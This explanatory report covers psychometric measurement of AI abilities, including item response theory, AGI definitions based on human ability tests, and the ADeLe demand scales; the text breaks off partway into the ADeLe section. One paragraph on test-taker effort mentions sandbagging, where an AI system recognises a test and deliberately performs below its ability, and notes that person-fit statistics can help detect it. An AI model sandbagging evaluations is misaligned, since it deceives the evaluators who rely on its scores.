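# Measuring the cognitive abilities of highly capable AI systems, and using the results in governance

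## How psychological tests measure an ability

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities and traits. Psychologists cannot observe an ability such as reasoning directly, so they infer it from people's answers to a test. Over more than a century, they have worked out when this inference is sound and how large its error is. Researchers now apply these methods to artificial intelligence (AI), especially to large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text and can answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The scores also matter outside research. Companies consult them when deciding what safeguards a new model needs, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers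 of the most capable models.

The usual score is the percentage of correct answers, which is hard to interpret by itself. It depends on how difficult the questions are, and it stops rising once a model answers nearly all of them correctly. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, compare it with a thermometer reading. People can trust the height of a mercury column as a measure of temperature because they understand how heat expands mercury. If one model scores 86% on a benchmark and another 84%, nobody has a comparable understanding of what the two-point difference means. It could reflect a real difference in ability, or noise.

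In testing, an item is one question or task, and a test-taker is the person or system that answers it. For AI, the test-taker is a model with a stated configuration and set of tools, because the same model may do much better with a web browser or more time to reason.

### Correlations and the general factor

The statistical study of ability began in 1904 with *General Intelligence*, by the English psychologist Charles Spearman. He examined 22 boys at a preparatory school, all of whom took music lessons. He had their rankings in four school subjects and in music, and he tested how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. For every pair of these six measures, he calculated a correlation, a number that is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

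| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. A boy who did well in French tended to do well in mathematics and, more oddly, to have a good ear for pitch. Spearman also noticed that the numbers fall off in almost the same order in every row, and a simple model predicts this. Suppose that each score is the sum of one ability common to all the tests and of something specific to that test. Let λ (lambda), the test's *loading*, be the correlation between the test and the common ability. Then the correlation between any two tests i and j is the product of their loadings:

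r(i, j) = λ(i) × λ(j)

Dividing English's correlation with a third subject by mathematics' correlation with that subject should therefore give the same ratio whichever third subject is used, because its loading cancels out. In Spearman's table the ratio is 1.11 for classics, 1.00 for French, 1.20 for pitch and 1.00 for music, which is about as steady as could be expected from a sample of 22 boys.

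Factor analysis generalizes this reasoning. The analyst looks for a small number of unobserved dimensions, called factors, and estimates how strongly each test depends on each factor (its loadings), so that the factors and loadings reproduce the table of correlations. A single factor, which psychologists call the general factor or *g*, often accounts for much of the table but seldom all of it. For example, Spearman compared two Latin exercises with two French ones and found that the ability common to the Latin pair overlapped by only 74% with the ability common to the French pair, and the rest was specific to one language.

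Researchers still dispute what the general factor, *g*, is. Spearman believed that he had found a "common fundamental Function" behind all intellectual work, but positive correlations can arise without one. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes an alternative that Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916: any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes, and this overlap alone makes their scores correlate. On another account, mutualism, separate abilities help one another grow, so that a larger vocabulary makes it easier to improve at reasoning, and vice versa. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested this on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests again about a year and a half later. People with better vocabulary gained more in reasoning, and vice versa, and the mutualism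 model fitted the changes better than a model in which *g* drove them. The study covered only two abilities over a short period of life, and it does not rule out a general ability. Still, *g* is primarily a summary of how people differ from one another, and it does not by itself show that each person has a single underlying mechanism. The same caution applies to the general factors that researchers have since extracted from the scores of AI models.

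Many modern intelligence tests are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a hierarchy of abilities that Kevin McGrew put together in 1997 from two older schemes, as *Giftedness* recounts. John Carroll's scheme had a general factor, *g*, at the top, while Raymond Cattell and John Horn's had none. Even Carroll conceded that *g* might be a mathematical artifact, in passages collected in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*. CHC keeps *g* at the top. Below it are broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving novel problems without the help of earlier learning), comprehension-knowledge (understanding and using what one's culture and schooling teach) and short-term working memory (holding information in mind and manipulating it). The lowest level consists of narrow abilities, such as knowledge of words; *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement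 Relations for Mathematics* counts more than 80 of them. Psychologists have not settled how many broad abilities there are. The same article uses about eight, while *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* gives 17. The groupings are based on how scores correlate among people, so they may not carry over to other kinds of test-taker.

### From right and wrong answers to an ability

Factor analysis usually starts from scores on whole tests. Item response theory (IRT) starts one level down, from a grid with a row for each test-taker, a column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for a right or a wrong answer. It is a family of models that give the probability of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. The simplest member bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960:

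P = σ(θ − b)

Here P is the probability that the test-taker answers the item correctly, θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale as ability. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Since σ(0) = 0.5, an item's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and to 95% when it is three units above.

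The Rasch model treats all items as equally good at separating the strong from the weak. The two-parameter model drops that restriction:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

The new symbol a is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. With a = 2, a test-taker one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time; with a = 0.5, only 62% of the time. (A three-parameter version adds a floor for guessing, which on a four-option multiple-choice item is about 25%.)

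Whether a percentage score is good enough depends on which of the two models fits the test. Stanford University's *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, includes a proof that under the Rasch model the number of correct answers contains all the information the test provides about θ, so it does not matter *which* items the test-taker got right. Under the two-parameter model it does matter, and a good score has to give more weight to the items that discriminate well. On the evidence so far, AI benchmarks need this weighting. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted both models to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, which test behavior such as refusing harmful requests. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold between the items of each benchmark, and the Rasch model failed a statistical test on all eight.

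Some items even discriminate backwards, with stronger test-takers doing worse on them than weaker ones. Such items are usually faulty. According to Stanford University, Sang Truong and colleagues screened nine benchmarks for them in 2025. In the best case, human experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious items were faulty. Some had the wrong answer in the key, and for others the grading program did not accept "$7.00" as equal to "7".

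The estimate of a test-taker's ability is the value of θ that makes their actual answers most probable under the model. Suppose that three Rasch items have difficulties of −1, 1 and 3, and that a test-taker gets the two easier ones right and the hardest one wrong. Multiplying the probabilities of these three outcomes gives 0.19 at θ = 0, 0.39 at θ = 1, 0.51 at θ = 2, 0.43 at θ = 3 and 0.25 at θ = 4. The product peaks near θ = 2.1, so that is the estimate.

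This procedure fails if the test-taker gets all three items right, because the product then keeps rising with θ and never peaks. The analyst has to add an assumption about how abilities are likely to be distributed, and with a test this easy the estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

An item's difficulty (b) and discrimination (a) are also unknown in advance, so analysts estimate them from the same grid of answers, a step called calibration. The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so analysts usually set the average ability in the calibration group to 0 and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, to 1. If abilities follow a bell curve, about one person in 3.5 million has an ability of θ = 5 or higher.

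### Information and the ceiling

Some items contribute more than others to the precision of an estimate, and IRT gives a formula for how much. In the two-parameter model the information that one item adds about a test-taker of ability θ is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

The term P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when the test-taker has an even chance. It shrinks towards zero as success or failure becomes certain, which makes sense: an answer that everyone could have predicted adds nothing. Discrimination enters as a square, so an item with a = 2 is worth four items with a = 1 to a test-taker whose ability equals its difficulty. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate, its typical distance from the true value, is approximately one over the square root of the total:

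SE(θ) = 1/√(total information)

A test of twenty items, all with a = 1 and b = 1, measures a test-taker with θ = 1 more precisely than one with θ = 5. At θ = 1, the probability of success on each item is 0.5, so P(1 − P) = 0.25 and the total information is 20 × 0.25 = 5. The standard error is 1/√5, or about 0.45. At θ = 5, the probability of success on each item is σ(4), or about 0.982, so P(1 − P) is about 0.0177 and the total information is about 0.35. The standard error is then about 1.7, nearly four times as large.

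A test's ceiling is the point above which it can no longer tell strong test-takers apart. The effect is gradual. A test-taker with θ = 5 has a 70% chance of getting all twenty items right, and one with θ = 7 has a 95% chance, so these two very different abilities will usually produce the same perfect score. Only harder items raise the ceiling. Twenty items with b = 5 would bring the standard error at θ = 5 back down to 0.45, while it would take about 283 items of the original difficulty to do the same. Items that discriminate better would make the test even less precise at θ = 5. If the twenty items had a = 2, the standard error at θ = 1 would fall by half to 0.22, but at θ = 5 it would rise to about 6.

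Spearman's own tests of touch ran into a ceiling. He started with a set of weights by Francis Galton, but some subjects could reliably tell apart even the closest pair, which differed by one part in a hundred, so he had to extend the range. Anyone can do this with weights by making two of them more alike, but it is much less clear how to write a reasoning problem that is two units harder than the hardest one on a test.

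### What a score means

A small standard error means that a score is precise under the statistical model used to estimate it, but doesn't establish that the score measures the intended ability or can be compared with another score.

*Reliability* is the consistency of scores when a measurement is repeated. Spearman found that a boy's mark on one examination paper correlated at 0.86 on average with his mark on another paper in the same subject. Low reliability hides real relationships, because noise in either score pulls the correlation between them towards zero. To show how to correct for this, Spearman had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The bands they hit correlated at only 0.52, although the bands they aimed at were identical. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives almost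 exactly 1, the correlation between the bands they aimed at. Repeated measurement is easier with a language model than with a person, who remembers an item after seeing it once. A tester can put the same item to a model a hundred times in separate sessions and count how often it succeeds.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A reliable test can lack it. A bathroom scale gives consistent readings, for example, but they don't measure skill at arithmetic. Psychologists disagree about what makes a test valid. Ohio University's *Assessment Glossary*, which follows the National Council on Measurement in Education, defines validity by how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. The Dutch psychometrician Denny Borsboom, whose view Truong and Koyejo adopt, sets a stricter condition, that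 the ability must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. On his view, a test can be invalid even when a lot of evidence supports it. On either view, a good statistical fit is not enough to establish validity. A benchmark of programming problems copied from the web might fit the Rasch model perfectly but measure how much code each AI model has memorised rather than how well it can program.

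*Measurement invariance* is the condition that a score means the same thing in two groups of test-takers. In IRT terms, people from either group who have the same θ must have the same chance of success on each item. A science test with long English word problems breaks the condition for pupils who are still learning English, because they will fail items whose science they know. Psychologists routinely check for invariance between groups of people. *Age and Sex Invariance of the Woodcock-Johnson IV Tests of Cognitive Abilities* reports one such check on a well-known intelligence battery. The condition is much harder to meet between people and AI models. Repeating a string of twenty digits backwards strains almost any adult's working memory, but a language model has the digits in its input the whole time, so its success on the same item probably doesn't reflect the same ability.

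Scores also differ in what they are measured against. A *norm-referenced* scale places a test-taker relative to a population of other test-takers. IQ, for example, sets the average of the reference population at 100. A *criterion-referenced* scale, such as the one used in a driving test, has levels that depend on what a task requires, regardless of who takes it. Norm-referenced scales become uninformative above the best performers in the population. Spearman remarked that the best boy in a school cannot prove his full capabilities for want of competitors. He ranks first, but his rank doesn't show whether he is slightly or vastly better than the second. The same applies to an AI system that outperforms everybody in the reference population. A criterion-referenced scale avoids this problem in principle, but somebody still has to define levels beyond those that people reach and find tasks to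 test them.

Comparing scores from different tests requires *linking*, which puts the scores on one scale. A common method uses an anchor test, which National Academies Press' *Glossary* defines as a set of items that appears in both tests. Suppose that analysts calibrate two tests separately with the Rasch model, and that the shared items have an average difficulty of 0.5 on one and 1.3 on the other. Because the items are the same, the two scales must have their zeros in different places, and adding 0.8 to every ability on the first scale makes it comparable with the second. Analysts can also link the tests through test-takers who took both. Without shared items or shared test-takers, they cannot tell whether low scores result from a harder test or a less able group.

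*Adaptive testing* applies the information formula during the test. The computer keeps a running estimate of θ, picks the item with the most information at that value, updates the estimate after the answer and picks again. Strong test-takers soon stop seeing easy items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to recover a model's score on several of the benchmarks, cutting the cost by 97 to 99%. However, the method cannot raise a test's ceiling, because it can only choose among existing items.

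The last of these notions, *contamination*, means that test items have leaked into the data from which a model learned. It rarely arises in human testing, except when an examination paper leaks. Language models learn from text on the web, where many benchmarks are published, so a model may have been trained on the questions and their answers. If only some items leaked, the model will do suspiciously well on those and its pattern of answers will look odd. But if all of them leaked, the pattern can look normal even though the estimate of θ is too high.

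### What human testing takes for granted

The methods above grew up around schoolchildren, recruits and patients, and they lean on conditions that such people mostly satisfy.

Calibrating test items requires a large supply of comparable test-takers, and human datasets often include thousands. If everyone in a small group passes an item, the results can't set a lower limit on its difficulty. If an item happens to separate the stronger test-takers from the weaker ones perfectly, its estimated discrimination is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect of small samples using fewer than 200 models. They divided the models into two halves, took the 25 items that discriminated best in one half, and checked the same items in the other. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Mild prior assumptions about plausible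 values raised that to 68%, which makes the problem manageable but doesn't eliminate it. The most capable AI system has few comparable systems at any time, and many of those are its own predecessors or closely related models.

Testers also rely on having items whose difficulty ranges from below the test-taker's ability to above it. For human test-takers, this mostly takes careful design, because people wrote the items and testers can usually find other people who fail them. A highly capable AI system may answer nearly every existing item correctly, which puts it in the same position as the test-taker with θ = 5 in the example.

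IRT also assumes that, among test-takers of the same ability, answers to different items are independent. This lets the analyst multiply probabilities and add up information across items. Several questions on one reading passage violate this assumption, because a pupil who misunderstands the passage will tend to miss them all. Twenty such items therefore carry less information than the formula gives. Similarly, an AI model may fail a whole block of items because they share a prompt format it handles badly, or pass a whole block because they share a source it has memorised.

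Spearman had most trouble with the assumption that people taking a test make an honest effort. In one session, he had boys pass weights and grey cards round a room, and the masters left after a few minutes. He saw that some boys were zealous and others "visibly indifferent". The scores correlated with school performance at just 0.12 and 0.13, compared with an average of 0.51 in a properly supervised test of pitch at the same school. The weights and cards were also ill suited to group testing, so lack of effort doesn't fully explain the low correlations, but Spearman found the session interesting mainly for what it revealed about goodwill. An AI system may recognise that it is taking a test and deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. One way they try to detect it is with person-fit statistics, which flag improbable patterns of answers.

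## Tests built on human psychology: "A Definition of AGI" and Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with the breadth of human thinking, as opposed to one that excels at a single kind of task. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to their co-author Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. People now apply it to very different systems. Psychologists define general intelligence as the factor *g*, but AI researchers have argued about AGI largely without reference to it, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes.

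Two groups have since drawn on psychology to assess progress towards AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts human test batteries to AI and scores two models. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew up their own list of abilities and a procedure for testing them. Both groups list ten abilities, but the lists differ, as do the rules about what help a system may use during the test.

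### The standard of a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI system that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth. The comparison is with one person, so a system doesn't need the combined expertise of all educated people. Physical skills such as movement and touch don't count. The standard is still more demanding than it sounds, because a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the test, which many people with a college degree have not.

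The definition is based on CHC theory, and Kevin McGrew, who assembled that theory, is one of the paper's 33 authors. The definition has ten domains, most of them closely related to CHC's broad abilities, and each contributes up to 10 percentage points to the total. Both models in the table are from the American company OpenAI.

| Domain | Examples of tasks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
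| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, popular culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Spotting a missing letter, proofreading a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, discovering a rule, planning a trip | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reversing a list, answering questions on a film | 2% | 4% |
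| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story two days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognising and generating images, rotating shapes mentally | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, copying and reacting quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

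The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed dataset or an automatic test. Anyone can give the tasks to a system and grade its answers, using the best tests available at the time.

Some tasks come almost unchanged from psychologists' tests. To test induction, the discovery of an underlying rule, Hendrycks and colleagues use Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out the pattern in a grid of shapes and finds the missing piece. They keep two private sets of these puzzles, present them both as pictures and in words, and average the system's percentile among people over the two sets. In each format, the system earns one point for reaching the 50th percentile, or two for reaching the 90th. It earns another point if it makes fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the test-taker has to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback and abandon it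 when it changes without warning.

Much of the knowledge domain consists of school examinations. American pupils sit Advanced Placement examinations at the end of college-level courses, and the top mark of 5 shows proficiency in the subject. A 5 in each of two sciences is enough for full marks in science. Elsewhere the threshold is a score on an existing AI benchmark, such as 95% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. A tester should also check that the system still succeeds when the questions are rephrased, to guard against contamination.

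The memory tests needed more adaptation. A person who hears a phone number on Monday and repeats it on Wednesday must have stored it, but a language model might still have Monday's conversation in its input, so the tester has to open a new session. In one task, the system reads a 3,000-word story and answers questions about the plot after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, with web search and other tools switched off. Tools are also off in the test for invented facts, which a system passes if it makes up answers to fewer than 5% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark.

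Because the points come in steps, they show that a system passed a threshold but very little about how far it exceeded it. GPT-5 has all ten points for mathematics, and a far better mathematician would also have ten. A zero can understate a system's ability. The two points for visual reasoning require proficiency at every skill tested, including scores above 80% on five benchmarks, so GPT-5 could be competent at some of those skills despite its zero.

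### What the total hides

GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's. Mathematics and reasoning account for 13 of those points. Another ten come from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it could not process images or sound, and two more come from working-memory tasks that involve images or mixed media. A good part of the rise therefore comes from handling new kinds of input and output. Speed and both kinds of long-term memory didn't improve. In August 2026, the project's website still listed only these two totals, so the latest published profile describes a model from 2025.

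A system can have a high total score while scoring zero in one domain. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that reaches 90% by being perfect in nine domains but cannot store new memories, which they compare to amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile of domain scores. They also concede that weighting the domains equally is only one reasonable choice. GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 51% if long-term memory storage counted double and the other nine weights shrank in proportion, and would rise to 62% if mathematics counted double instead.

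The plain sum also lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence means adequacy across all the domains, and compares models under different exponents p for combining the scores. With each domain scored from 0 to 1, a power mean does this:

M(p) = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p)/10)^(1/p)

An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average, and smaller exponents penalise unevenness. At p = 0.5, GPT-5 drops to 49% and GPT-4 to 15%, while a system with 57% in every domain would stay at 57%. As p approaches zero, a score of zero in one domain pulls the whole mean down to zero, and the index no longer distinguishes GPT-4 from GPT-5. The right exponent depends on how much a weakness in one domain impairs the others, which no formula can determine.

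Developers work around the weak domains. They put an entire collection of code into a model's input because the model can't remember it from last week, or attach a search engine because its recall is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs take a lot of computation and won't stretch to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context, and that search can't replace a memory of the model's own experiences. Somebody who only wants the code fixed may not care how the system does it. So it matters whether a test measures the model alone or the model together with its workarounds.

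### Google DeepMind's faculties and testing procedure

CHC theory comes mainly from correlations between test scores. Burnell and colleagues derived ten "faculties" from a wider range of evidence, including brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and suppressing an impulse). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

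DeepMind's framework differs from *A Definition of AGI* in ways that change a system's profile. Speed is a tenth of the score in *A Definition of AGI*, but Burnell and colleagues would report it separately from the faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They also make metacognition a full faculty, while the earlier scheme gives it no domain of its own. They treat memory as a single faculty, on the grounds that short-term and long-term memory are mechanisms of the human brain that an AI system may not share. If the three memory domains in the table were merged, GPT-5 would score 8 out of 30 for memory and have no zero in its profile, so the most striking finding of Hendrycks and colleagues depends on how they divided abilities.

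The testing procedure has three stages. Testers first give the system a broad suite of tasks that covers every faculty. Each task should isolate one ability, the items should be private so that no system can have trained on them, and an independent party should audit the tasks and the results. The tasks should range from easy to hard for people, and their formats should vary, since the quirks of a single format can inflate or lower a score.

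A large sample of people then does the same tasks, with the same instructions, response format and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, a lower bar than the "well-educated adult". Finally, testers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. They can average the task scores or fit an IRT model. Either way, they should report the uncertainty, which arises partly because an AI system may answer the same question differently each time.

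Burnell and colleagues describe several profiles, including a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties. Most of the people whose scores set those medians would not meet this standard. If the ten scores were unrelated among people, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities correlate positively, which raises the share, but it would still be only one in 11 if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves.

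Burnell and colleagues test the whole system, including any tools and modules built into it. Developers often don't disclose how a product works inside, its parts may be impossible to separate, and a score for the bare model wouldn't show how the product performs in use. The drawback is that the same model seems more intelligent when engineers put better software around it. Tools can also change what a question tests. A question about a historical event tests memory, but if the system can search the web, it only tests searching. Burnell and colleagues would decide such cases test by test, and require only that people taking the same test get the same tools.

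Hendrycks and colleagues switch tools off for arithmetic and factual recall but allow web search for questions about current affairs. Whether tools should be on depends on the purpose of the test. An employer choosing a product needs to know what the whole system can do, while a researcher studying what a model has learned needs the tools off. Either way, a score is hard to use unless the tester states which tools were allowed.

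Burnell and colleagues have so far published a plan for measurement. They report no scores for real systems, and the three profiles they show are of hypothetical ones. They judged the existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and said they were working with academic researchers to build private tests.

### The case for starting with people

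The strongest reason to borrow from human psychology is that psychologists have already carefully sorted cognitive abilities. CHC theory summarises more than a century of factor analysis, and according to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give one person at a time have followed it, openly or implicitly, since the late 1990s or 2000s. Using the theory also helps AI developers notice abilities they might not think to test. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, which mathematics, coding and science benchmarks would not have revealed.

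A list fixed in advance also makes it harder to choose flattering tests. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compares several ways of defining AGI as possible standards for public decisions. *A Definition of AGI* gets high marks for being testable, for naming its comparison group, and for breadth, because a system can't pass by excelling at a favorable subset of the domains. It gets only partial marks for stability, because someone can still choose the weights and how to adapt the tests, and for autonomy, because it doesn't make clear whether a system must act without prompting. Of the other approaches, only definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills do as well.

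Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and assigned these marks alone, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other raters would agree. The mark for testability seems generous, because Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders could give the same system different totals.

Results stated in human terms are also easier to understand. A minister who has never heard of GSM8K can follow the statement that a system finds hidden rules better than 90% of adults. But the minister may also assume that the system resembles a person with that score in other ways.

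### Whether the tests transfer to machines

A century of human testing has established how to administer an intelligence test consistently, but not that the test measures the same property in an AI model. Aguilera Briones explicitly leaves construct validity and measurement invariance as open questions. Hernández-Orallo had earlier argued against using human tests directly on machines. He made that argument before GPT-4 existed, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter in an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) volume on AI and skills.

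His first objection is that psychologists design a test for a particular population, and the scores can lose their meaning outside it. A model can reverse a list of numbers because the list stays in its input, so its success may not carry over to other memory tasks the way a person's usually does. GPT-5 earned both available points for working memory with text, but neither of the two for sound and only one of the four for images.

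The categories themselves may not transfer to AI either. Hernández-Orallo points out that quite different abilities may be grouped together only because they are correlated in humans, and that similar ones may be separated because different genes or parts of the brain handle them. GPT-4 scored 8 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 out of 10 for on-the-spot (fluid) reasoning, which would be a very odd profile in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues keep the human categories but accept part of this argument. They doubt that fluid reasoning must predict an AI's results on many other tests, as it does for people, so they give it no more weight than any other domain.

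Hernández-Orallo prefers a list of 14 abilities that he and Karina Vold compiled from psychology, AI and research on animals. They treated two abilities as separate if any system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one and fail at the other. This avoids relying on correlations between abilities in humans, but someone has to judge what is conceivable.

He also objects that engineers can build a system for a particular test. Whenever researchers took up a new type of IQ problem, they soon had a program that excelled at it and could do nothing else. Something similar happened with school science exams. In 2016, no AI system came close to passing one for American fourth-graders. Three years later some did well, but Hernández-Orallo reports that small changes to the questions could still make them fail.

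This happened even with the Winograd Schema Challenge, which was designed to prevent it. In a typical item, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the test-taker has to say what "it" refers to. Answering was supposed to require common sense about trophies and suitcases, but several AI systems did well by exploiting word order and other statistical traces in how people had written the questions. Hernández-Orallo compares them to Clever Hans, a horse that solved problems with the help of unintended cues. Researchers replaced the test with a much larger one, WinoGrande, and language models soon did well on that too.

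*A Definition of AGI* uses both kinds of test. It treats a score above 85% on WinoGrande as strong evidence of sentence-level reading comprehension. It also uses Raven's matrices, one of the IQ test formats on which Hernández-Orallo says success had shown no real progress in AI. The private puzzle sets and rephrased questions make shortcuts less likely, but they don't show that a model's success has the same implications as a person's.

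Some of his objections are weaker now. He noted that when people said AI could solve two problems, they usually meant two different systems, one for each problem. Hendrycks and colleagues test a single model on all ten domains. A model that does well at mathematics, reading and matrix puzzles is also harder to dismiss as a trick than a program built for one IQ test. His point about populations still holds, because it doesn't depend on how general the system is. He also noted that people and machines use very different amounts of data and computation, which neither list of abilities takes into account.

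Burnell and colleagues respond to the problem by measuring what a system can accomplish, without assuming anything about how it does so. That is enough for the tasks tested, since a system that solves a problem in an unfamiliar way has still solved it. But the method matters for untested tasks, because it determines where the system will fail. Their requirement to test each faculty in several formats helps, because a shortcut that works in one format will often fail in another. The human baseline could also help if testers compared results item by item. If the items people find hardest aren't the ones the system tends to fail, its overall percentile is a poor guide to how it will perform on new tasks.

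Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work. They also expect AI systems to develop abilities that fit none of the ten faculties, and say that some systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings with laser range-finding.

### Using a profile in policy

Policymakers are likely to encounter these tests through claims that AGI has or hasn't arrived. One argument that it has is that current systems outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks. Aguilera Briones shows that comparisons with the same adult can support opposite verdicts. A system may pass if it only has to outperform the adult on a broad selection of tasks, but GPT-5 fails if it has to match the adult in all ten domains.

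Those who say that AGI is here can reply that the definition sets the wrong standard, because a system that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do should not fail for lacking the adult's long-term memory. Aguilera Briones accepts that this objection has force, but treats it as an argument for a different definition, which people should make openly while declaring their own interest in the outcome. The same demand applies to Aguilera Briones, whose criteria also reflect a view of what a definition is for. Aguilera Briones responds that the criteria do not certify any system as AGI and that anybody can inspect and challenge them. This is a fair defense, but a government still has to choose between the definitions.

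A profile supports narrower conclusions much better. For a given configuration and comparison group, it shows where a system matched people and where it fell behind, and it can show whether a new version has closed a particular gap. For example, a regulator could reasonably use GPT-5's results to question a claim that the model, used on its own, would remember a patient's history from one session to the next.

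The total score supports fewer conclusions. A score of 57% doesn't mean that 57% of the work of building AGI is finished, because some points may be harder to gain than others. It doesn't forecast unemployment either, since Hendrycks and colleagues say that their measure doesn't directly predict automation. They also distinguish AGI from AI that could engineer a pandemic pathogen and AI that could attack power grids and financial systems, either of which might arrive earlier. A government that waited for a score of 100% before requiring safeguards could be too late to guard against either kind of AI.

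Neither list of abilities covers what a system *tends* to do, such as how readily it takes risks. Burnell and colleagues say these tendencies need separate tests, and that anyone deploying a system must still test it on the work it will do.

The OECD has also asked experts to judge AI's capabilities instead of giving the tests to machines. The project, published in 2017 and described by Hernández-Orallo, covered three areas of the OECD's international assessment of adult skills. Experts can take into account a system's fragility, which a percentage of correct answers doesn't show, but their ratings depend on how well they know the latest systems. Hernández-Orallo regards such ratings as a practical stopgap. For new tests, he recommends scales that don't depend on any population of test-takers, human or artificial.

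## Scales of task demands: the ADeLe method

Hernández-Orallo objected to giving human tests to machines and recommended scales that do not depend on any population of test-takers, human or artificial. He has since helped to build such scales. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) grade every test item for how much it requires of each of 18 abilities, then look for the level at which a given model starts to fail. They call the graded collection of items ADeLe (annotated demand levels). *Nature* published the study in 2026.

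A demand level is the amount of one ability that an item requires, according to a written rubric. The rubric replaces the step in IRT where analysts estimate an item's difficulty from the answers of many test-takers. This makes the scale criterion-referenced, so a model's score stays the same when new models join the comparison. This is an advantage because the population of AI models changes every few months. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) cite two factor analyses of language models, done at about the same time. One found three factors behind the scores and the other a single general factor, most likely because they covered different models.

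### How a language model grades an item

Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning. They refine seven of the 14 abilities in a list Hernández-Orallo compiled with Vold, leaving out those that don't apply to text, such as auditory processing. Five more cover knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make an item harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely something similar is to have appeared on the web or in a textbook, so a model may have memorised an item with low atypicality. Volume grows with the time a competent person needs to read and finish the task. Ten easy sums in one item require no more arithmetic skill than one easy sum, but a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right about 60% of the time.

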